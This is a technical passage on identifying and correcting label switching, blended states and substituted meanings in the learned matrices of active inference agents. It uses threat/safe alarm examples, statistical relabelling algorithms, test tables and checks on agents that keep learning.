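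The action must also have the effect the agent assumes. If lockdowns succeed only 60% of the time and threats are present half the time beforehand, one in five lockdowns leaves a threat in place. Alarms then sound at 24% of the following steps, and the agent adds all of them to the "safe" column. And if a lockdown cuts power to the alarm, silence follows every lockdown whether or not a threat remains, and the agent would associate "safe" with the silence of a disabled alarm.

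### Ordering constraints

An ordering constraint only requires one quantity to be larger in one state than in another. For example, alarms must be more common under threat. It supplies no labelled steps or numbers. Zhu and Fan (2018), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, trace the idea to Richardson and Green (1997), who suggested numbering the components of a mixture of bell curves from the lowest mean to the highest.

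The method takes little work and can work very well. In Stan's experiment with 1,000 data points, unequal priors had left one run in the wrong order, and ordering the two centres brought all four runs into agreement. The case study also proves that if the prior treats the components alike, imposing an order does not change any result that doesn't depend on the labels. Ordering a single parameter is enough, even when each component has many.

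Other statisticians have been wary of ordering constraints. Young reports that Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000) tried various orderings on a mixture of three bell curves and called the results "disturbing". Zhu and Fan cite the same paper, along with Jasra and colleagues, for cases in which an ordering does not fully resolve the labels. They add that choosing a constraint becomes hard when each component has many dimensions. Kunkel and Peruggia note another objection, that a strict constraint can be too informative. According to Young, Richardson and Green themselves stressed processing the output under several orderings before settling on one.

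Ordering the states by a quantity becomes unreliable when that quantity hardly differs between them. Suppose alarms have probability 0.50 under threat and 0.45 under safe, while a camera tells the two states apart easily. With 100 observations credited to each column, the estimated alarm probabilities will be in the wrong order about 24% of the time. In those cases, renumbering the states by alarm rate would swap two labels that were correct based on the camera data. If the alarm probabilities were equal, sorting the columns by their estimates would create an average gap of about 0.06 between them from sampling error alone.

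If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the same 100 observations per column give estimates about 14 standard errors apart, so the constraint is safe. An ordering therefore works for columns of probabilities when a single entry clearly separates the states and the designer has good reason to know the direction of the difference. That direction is not always obvious. For example, birds may fall silent when a predator approaches, and a designer who assumed that threats are noisy would reverse the names every time.

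A counting agent can apply the rule by renumbering A, B and D together whenever the order is wrong. A reply in the Stan user forum thread *Manual ordering of two simplexes for emission probabilities in multinomial HMM* discusses a similar step for hidden Markov models, and says that reordering after the fit is more efficient but does not make the model's parameters identified. An ordering also does not help two identical columns separate, because equal columns never violate it.

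It does little to prevent substitution either. In the earlier static model where both threats and wind can set off the alarm, requiring a higher average alarm rate under "threat" cuts the 24 relabellings to 12. The "threat" factor can still track wind, or whether exactly one of threat and wind is present. A stricter rule would require a higher alarm rate under "threat" at each level of the other factor. Six relabellings satisfy this rule, and in two of them "threat" still means wind, because wind raises the alarm rate with or without a threat.

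### What each anchor can prevent

| Anchor | Label switching | Blending | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal starting counts | Usually, if roughly right | Help columns separate early, with no lasting hold | Only if they distinguish the joint states |
| Fixed column | Yes, for that state | Protects the column's numbers, but other conditions can share the state | Only if other variables produce different columns |
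| Exclusive observation | Yes, for that state | Yes, if every state has one | Yes, if nothing else causes it |
| Assigned cases | Yes, if typical and early | Yes, with enough cases of each state | Yes, if they cover the other variables |
| Teacher's channel | Yes, if its matrix is fixed | Yes, if its error rate is known | Yes, if the teacher reports the right variable |
| Known action | Yes, if its effect is asymmetric | Partly, for the states it leads to | Yes, if it changes only that variable |
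| Ordering constraint | Yes, if the states differ clearly | No | No |

### Choosing an anchor

A designer can use these limits to narrow the choice before running anything.

1. List every rule, preference and display that refers to a state by name. Only those names need anchors. A monitor that adds up both joint states called "threat" does not depend on which of them is windy.

2. Check whether observations could determine those states even without names. If two states look alike or fail the tests on sequences, starting counts and orderings cannot help. The choice is then between a new sensor, labelled cases, an informative action, and one name for the whole group.

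3. Write out the relabellings that remain and find an anchor that excludes each wrong one. With several factors, this usually means labelled cases in which the other variables differ, or an action that changes only the named variable.

4. Ask what else could trigger the anchor. Breaking glass may come from a dropped bottle. Estimate the error rate from confirmed cases and put that rate into the matrix instead of a 0 or a 1.

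5. Work out how often the anchor will occur in the first few hundred steps. The glass sound occurs about once in 40 steps when threats take up half the time, which is often enough. If it occurred once in 2,000, the agent would already have about 1,000 counts in each column when it first heard one. In that case, begin with a batch of labelled steps, or set the starting counts from them.

6. Decide what should stay the same if the environment changes. Fix the column if the name is meant to stand for a particular pattern of observations. If it stands for a condition in the world whose appearance may change, let the column adapt and keep a teacher, an exclusive observation or a known action in use for as long as the agent runs.

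7. Combine anchors that would fail for different reasons. Starting counts and an ordering constraint often rest on the same guess about alarms, so their agreement adds little. A guard's report and a lockdown are less likely to be wrong together.

8. Set aside some cases with known states before training, including a few in which the named variable and its most likely substitute disagree, such as a threat on a calm night. The agent must not learn from these, because the designer will need them to test the names.

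## Testing and realigning labels after learning

To find out what a learned state means, the designer has to compare it with cases whose true state is known. The designer cannot infer the meaning from accurate predictions or low free energy. Free energy is a sum over the states, so reordering them does not change it.

Reordering the states can fix label switching, but blending and most kinds of substitution require another round of learning, often with a better anchor or more data.

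Statisticians have tested the relabelling methods below on mixture models and hidden Markov models. Their use on an agent's counts is inferred from the mathematics, as is all the advice here on testing and monitoring agents. No published trial with active inference agents appears to cover either.

### Running the test

1. Train several copies of the agent from different starting counts. In DePasquale Lab's tutorial, two of five starts stopped at wrong answers. At that rate, five starts would all fail about 1% of the time. If the agent chooses its own actions, fit every copy to the same record, so that differences between copies come from learning and not from the data.

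2. Switch learning off, reset the agent's belief before each case, and hide any teacher's reports.

3. Present cases whose true state somebody has established independently. They should come from separate episodes, because 100 successive steps of one threat mostly repeat the same evidence.

4. For each case, note the state with the highest belief. Count the cases in a table with a row for each true state and a column for each learned state.

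Suppose an agent has states named "threat", "drill" and "safe", and the designer has 100 test episodes of each kind, with several readings in each. These invented counts show a permutation:

| True condition | Inferred "threat" | Inferred "drill" | Inferred "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 6 | 2 | 92 |
| Drill | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Safe | 1 | 95 | 4 |

Every row has one large entry, and no two of these entries share a column. The agent separates the three conditions well, but all three names are wrong.

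A blend looks different:

| True condition | Inferred "threat" | Inferred "drill" | Inferred "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| Drill | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| Safe | 2 | 45 | 53 |

Threats and drills share one state, and the other two states split the safe episodes. A designer who tested only threats would see 94% of them named correctly and might approve the agent.

To detect substitution, the test has to vary other conditions as well. Here the agent has a threat factor and a weather factor, and the designer tests the threat factor on 50 episodes of each combination:

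| True condition | Inferred "threat" | Inferred "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in wind | 46 | 4 |
| Threat in calm | 5 | 45 |
| Safe in wind | 44 | 6 |
| Safe in calm | 3 | 47 |

The factor takes the value "threat" in 51 of the 100 episodes with a threat and in 47 of the 100 without one, so it carries almost no information about threats. It takes that value in 90 of the 100 windy episodes and in 8 of the calm ones.

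### Summarising a table with mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing the inferred state reduces uncertainty about the true one. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of test cases with true state $i$ and inferred state $j$, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the row and column totals of those shares, it is

$$I = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,q_j}$$

The result, in bits, is 0 if the inferred state is unrelated to the true one. The maximum is 1 bit for two equally common conditions and 1.58 bits for three.

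| Table | Correct as named | Correct after the best reordering | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 4% | 92% | 1.14 bits |
| Blend | 51% | 51% | 0.66 bits |
| Substitution, scored against threat | 52% | 52% | 0.001 bits |
| Substitution, scored against weather | Does not apply | 91% | 0.56 bits |

Mutual information can't reveal a permutation either, because it sums over every cell in the table regardless of its position. The designer therefore also needs the first two percentages. A score reported only after reordering measures how well the agent separates the states, but not whether their labels are correct. The scores in the animal simulations must have been reported this way.

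Even a perfect model can score well below the maximum if its sensors are poor. In the original threat/safe model, an agent with the true matrices that receives a single reading per case scores only 0.40 bits out of 1. It is fairer to compare an agent's score with the score that reference matrices achieve on the same cases. Small tests also produce some mutual information by chance. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, the average is about 0.004 bits with 200 cases and 0.04 bits with 20, so the 0.001 bits in the table could easily be chance.

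The choice of test cases can hide the fact that a factor tracks something other than what it is labeled as. Suppose 80% of the test threats happen in wind, but only 20% of the safe episodes do. A factor that tracks the weather perfectly would then classify 80% of the cases correctly and have 0.28 bits of mutual information with threat. If windy and calm episodes were tested separately, the factor would show no relation to threat.

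The designer should also keep the full table of combinations, because a factor that tracks whether threat and weather agree can have no mutual information with either variable alone and still be highly informative about the pair.

### Finding the right order

After finding a permutation, the designer works out which learned state corresponds to which true one. Suppose the agent's sensor can give an alarm, a beep or silence, and the designer has reference columns for the three conditions, estimated from labelled episodes. The learned columns are those of the permuted agent.

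| Observation | Reference: threat | Reference: drill | Reference: safe | State 1, "threat" | State 2, "drill" | State 3, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Beep | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The cost of matching a learned column with a reference column is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For state 1 and drill, this is 0.04² + 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.004. The full cost matrix is:

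| Learned state | Threat | Drill | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, named "threat" | 0.252 | 0.004 | 0.736 |
| 2, named "drill" | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.001 |
| 3, named "safe" | 0.003 | 0.259 | 0.823 |

The assignment problem is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that their total is as small as possible. Here the best choice matches state 1 with drill, state 2 with safe and state 3 with threat, for a total of 0.008. The next best of the six possible matchings has a total of 0.512, and the existing names give 1.844. When the gap between the best and next best totals is wide, sampling error is unlikely to have determined the match.

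Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since sixteen states have about 21 trillion orderings. When the total cost is a sum over matched pairs, as it is here, the Hungarian algorithm finds the exact answer in a number of steps that grows roughly as $K^3$, which means thousands of steps for sixteen states. *Paradigm of Tunable Clustering Using Binarization of Consensus Partition Matrices*, which presents a method for combining groupings of genes, calls the matching problem NP-complete and uses a quick approximation, but this kind of cost doesn't require one.

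The labels can instead be matched to minimize errors on the table of test cases. Cron and West (2011), whose method Zhu and Fan describe, count the cases that each possible match would misclassify. Using these counts on the permutation table gives the same order, with 277 of the 300 cases correct. This method also tests the beliefs that a monitor would read, whereas comparing columns tests only A.

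### Applying the order everywhere

The old state 3 has to move to position 1, state 1 to position 2 and state 2 to position 3. In matrix form,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a' = aP^\top, \qquad b'_u = P\,b_u P^\top, \qquad d' = P\,d$$

where $a$, $b_u$ and $d$ are the Dirichlet counts behind A, B and D. As Heins and colleagues note, the counts have the same dimensions as the arrays they describe, so one $P$ serves for both. The designer must also reorder the agent's current belief, any stored beliefs it will use for later updates, and anything else it has learned state by state, such as rewards.

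The list of names, the monitor's weights and any preferences over states that the designer specified must keep their original order. Reordering them along with the learned arrays would preserve the mismatch.

The designer can check the reordering by recomputing the log-likelihood of a record afterward, as DePasquale Lab did. If the value changes by more than rounding error, either part of the model was not reordered with the rest or an array fixed during learning is incompatible with the new order.

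B is easy to realign incorrectly because both its rows and its columns stand for states. In Papastamoulis's example of a hidden Markov model, the transition matrix is stored as extra parameters, with one list for each state. The package's reordering function moves each state's list but not the entries within it, so the user has to reorder the entries separately.

If two columns of A are nearly equal, their matching costs nearly tie. With two states and two observations, matching columns amounts to sorting by alarm rate, so it fails just as often when the rates are close. The designer can then compare what happens next. Column $j$ of $AB_u$ gives the probability of each observation one step after the agent takes action $u$ in state $j$. Relabelling turns this matrix into

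$$(AP^\top)(PB_uP^\top) = AB_uP^\top$$

so only its columns move. The designer can therefore place $AB_u$ below A and solve the same kind of assignment problem. In the lull example, this would tell the two quiet states apart, although their columns in A are identical.

When a model has several factors, reordering the levels within a factor or swapping two factors is straightforward. For example, if the factor labeled "threat" tracks the weather and the one labeled "weather" tracks threat, swapping them corrects the labels. Swapping can't correct the "threat" label if no factor, alone or combined with another, carries information about threat.

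### Why reordering cannot repair a blend

Suppose the agent has merged threats and drills into one column with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for alarm, beep and silence, and has two copies of the safe column. Reordering these columns cannot produce one that describes threats alone. The best assignment has a mismatch of 0.86, about 100 times that in the permuted example.

The merged column doesn't determine how to split it, either. Its values are the average of the true threat and drill columns, but they are also the average of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and of infinitely many other pairs. To separate the states, the designer has to refit the model to the original observations, which is a good reason to keep them, or collect new ones.

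DePasquale Lab's failed runs show the same pattern. The true states have average observations of −2.5, 0 and 2.5. After alignment, one failed run has averages of −2.51, −2.44 and 1.28. Two of its states correspond to the lowest true state, and the third falls about halfway between the other two true states. Its squared error is 7.4 even with the states in the best order. The other failed run has an error of 2.8, and the three successful runs each have an error of 0.001.

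DePasquale Lab therefore recommends aligning runs first and then comparing their likelihoods. If runs match after alignment and have the same likelihood, they differed only in their labels. If not, at least one has probably stopped at a local optimum, and predictions on held-out data can help identify the better one. A small difference in likelihood is weaker evidence, since Zhang and colleagues note that it does not generally guarantee accurate matrices.

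### Aligning many runs without a reference

A designer may want to compare dozens of training runs before checking any names. The designer can treat each run as one draw from a sampler and align the runs with the methods statisticians use to align sampled parameter settings.

Stephens's algorithm from 2000 uses each run's probabilities that each case belongs to each state. As Papastamoulis describes it, the algorithm averages these probabilities over the runs, then reorders each run's states to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the average. It repeats both steps until nothing improves.

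For example, suppose three two-state runs give beliefs in state 1 of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for one episode, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for another. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The third run's divergence from these averages falls from 0.89 to 0.32 if its states are swapped, while swapping the states of either other run would raise that run's divergence. After the third run is swapped, the averages are 0.87 and 0.20, and another round produces no further swaps.

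Jasra and colleagues warn that the algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, so the user should start it from several sets of orderings. For example, if two runs have exactly opposite beliefs, their average is 0.5 for every case. Both orders then give the same loss, so the algorithm can leave both runs unchanged.

Pivot methods compare every run with one fixed reference, such as the run with the highest posterior probability. The pivotal reordering algorithm reorders a run's parameters to maximise their dot product with the reference parameters. Jasra and colleagues, and also Zhu and Fan, describe it as minimising this product, but that would select the worst match. Papastamoulis gives the correct version and notes that maximising the product is equivalent to minimising the distance. Jasra and colleagues add that a single reference can mislead when there are several different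 good solutions, because it represents only one of them.

The ECR (equivalence classes representatives) algorithm takes a reference list of which case belongs to which state and picks the label order that agrees with it most often. If the designer uses the known true states as the list, ECR becomes the test-table method described earlier.

Another approach is to follow a few cases that clearly belong to different states. In *pivmet*, Egidi, Pappadà and colleagues (2021) calculate how often each pair of cases falls in the same group, which does not depend on labels. They then choose one "pivot" case per group so that no two pivots ever share a group. In each draw, the group that contains a pivot takes that pivot's label. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) introduced the method and explains that it is fast because it needs no optimisation for each draw. A designer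 who already knows which states some cases belong to can use one clear episode each of threat, drill and safety as the pivots.

Egidi and colleagues discard any draw in which a group is empty or the pivots are not fully separated. For an agent, the discarded draws may be the runs with blended states, so the designer should report how many were discarded. Zhu and Fan tested a different method that also discards draws. On one mixture it needed about 90,000 extra draws, and they suspected that excluding draws non-randomly had distorted its estimates.

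Papastamoulis's R package label.switching contains eight relabelling algorithms, including ordering constraints, Stephens's method, pivotal reordering and three versions of ECR. Papastamoulis still maintains the package, and version 1.8, the current version in May 2026, has the same eight. The last column of the table below is mostly inferred from how each method works.

| Method | What it needs | When two states are nearly equal |
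|---|---|---|
| Ordering | One parameter per state | Sampling error can reverse the order |
| Pivotal reordering | All parameters and a reference set | Two orders have almost the same distance |
| ECR | The state assigned to each case and a reference list | Cases that fit both states add noise to the match |
| Stephens | The probability of every state for every case in every run | Two orders have almost the same divergence |
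| Pivotal units | One clearly separated case per state | Suitable cases may not exist, so many runs are lost |

Papastamoulis reports that relabeling 10,000 draws from a five-component model of 256 fish lengths took 57 seconds with Stephens's method, 3.5 with pivotal reordering, 3.4 with ECR and 0.1 with ordering. The package's probabilistic method took more than ten minutes. That method and pivotal reordering try every permutation, so Papastamoulis left them out of a test with nine components. Stephens's method stores 12.8 million probabilities for the fish data. An agent with a few dozen runs would rarely meet these time and memory limits.

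Zhu and Fan compared six methods for realigning labels on 100 points from three bell curves, two of which nearly coincide. Each method identified all ten points from the distant curve but misclassified between 24% and 37% of the points overall. Most of that error is unavoidable, since even someone who knew the exact curves would misclassify about 24%. The choice of method can therefore matter, but reordering labels cannot separate cases that the observations do not distinguish. Zhu and Fan found no clearly superior method and note that all of them can fail.

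Disagreement between relabelling methods can indicate that a model has too many states. Papastamoulis fitted a four-state hidden Markov model to 240 measurements of a fetal lamb's movements. Pairs of methods agreed on as few as 72% of the measurements, and six of the eight methods left one state with no measurements. Papastamoulis took this as a sign that four states may be too many.

Runs can agree with each other and still have the wrong labels. If most runs have learned the swapped order, Stephens's algorithm will reorder the correct runs to match them. The package has an option for supplying the true assignments, and for an agent, cases whose true state is known serve the same purpose.

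### Pooling counts before alignment

Learned models must be aligned before they are averaged. Suppose two copies of the threat/safe agent have each learned from 1,000 observations, but with the labels swapped. The first has 400 alarms and 100 silences under "threat", and 50 alarms and 450 silences under "safe". The second has the same counts in the opposite columns. Adding their counts gives 450 alarms and 550 silences in both columns. Both original models were accurate, but the combined model can't tell threat from safety, and further learning under the counting rule won't separate the identical columns.

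The mistake is harder to recognise when the pooled copies contribute unequal numbers of observations. If the second copy had learned from only 500 observations, the pooled alarm probabilities would be 0.57 under "threat" and 0.33 under "safe", which look like a plausible model of a weak sensor. Aligning the copies first gives the correct values of 0.8 and 0.1. Reordering the total after the counts have been added cannot recover these values, so anyone who combines counts from several agents should also keep each agent's counts separately.

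Jasra and colleagues show the same effect with the heights of 454 plants of two types. Averaging their sampler's output directly gives the two groups almost identical mean heights of 13.824 and 13.819 centimetres, and puts 52% of the plants in the first group. After alignment, the means are 13.747 and 13.897, and the first group has 80% of the plants. The original analysis estimated this share at 57%. Jasra and colleagues still consider the alignment successful because it revealed that one group accounts for most of the data, though this doesn't establish whether the groups match the two plant types.

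*Hierarchical Modeling for Rare Event Detection and Cell Subset Alignment*, a study of blood-cell measurements, uses the safer order of relabeling before averaging. It takes a reference classification from the end of the sampler's warm-up period, relabels each later draw to match it, and then averages the draws component by component.

### Checks while the agent keeps learning

A passed test covers only the matrices the agent had at the time, so the designer should repeat the test if the agent continues to learn. According to *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, implementations usually update A and B in a batch at the end of an episode, so the designer can conveniently test the new matrices then, before the agent uses them.

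A fixed set of labelled probe cases works well for detecting changes in the learned matrices. With learning switched off, unchanged matrices give identical beliefs on the same probes, so any difference comes from the updates. The designer should run the probes on a copy of the agent and never add them to the agent's counts.

A frozen copy of the matrices that passed the full test is also a useful reference. The designer can run the frozen and live copies on the same new observations and track how often they infer the same state. This needs no labels, so it can run continuously between probe tests. A fall in agreement does not show which copy is right, because the live copy may have drifted or may have adapted correctly to a worn sensor.

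Newly confirmed cases can settle that question, and the designer should decide in advance what result will stop further updates. Suppose a healthy agent recognises 90% of threats and each test uses 40 new ones. A rule that stops updates after ten or more misses would wrongly stop a healthy agent in 0.5% of tests. In 98% of tests, it would correctly stop an agent whose recognition rate had fallen to 60%. Over 100 tests, a healthy agent has about a 40% chance of at least one false stop. Requiring two failed tests in a row reduces that chance to about 0.3% but delays the warning. Confirmed safe cases need a similar limit, because an agent that called everything a threat would pass a test that used only threats.

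When a check fails, the designer can suspend updates, restore the last matrices that passed and build the full table for those that failed. If the table shows a permutation, the designer can realign the failed matrices. If it shows a blend or a substitution, continuing from their counts would preserve the fault. Until the cause is clear, the designer should replace any rule that depends on the state's name with one based on observations, such as halting after several alarms.

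How often to check the labels depends on how quickly the counts can change. An agent with thousands of counts in each column needs only occasional checks, but for one with a forgetting factor of 0.99, checking every 50 to 100 steps would be sensible.

Automatically realigning labels with the frozen copy is risky, because an assignment algorithm always returns some order, even when none is good. The designer should set a limit on the mismatch that remains after realignment and investigate any match that exceeds it. This limit would not have caught the agent that came to use "threat" mainly for storms, because its column barely changed. Probes from before the storms would have missed the change too. Only newly confirmed cases that included storms would have shown that the name no longer fitted.
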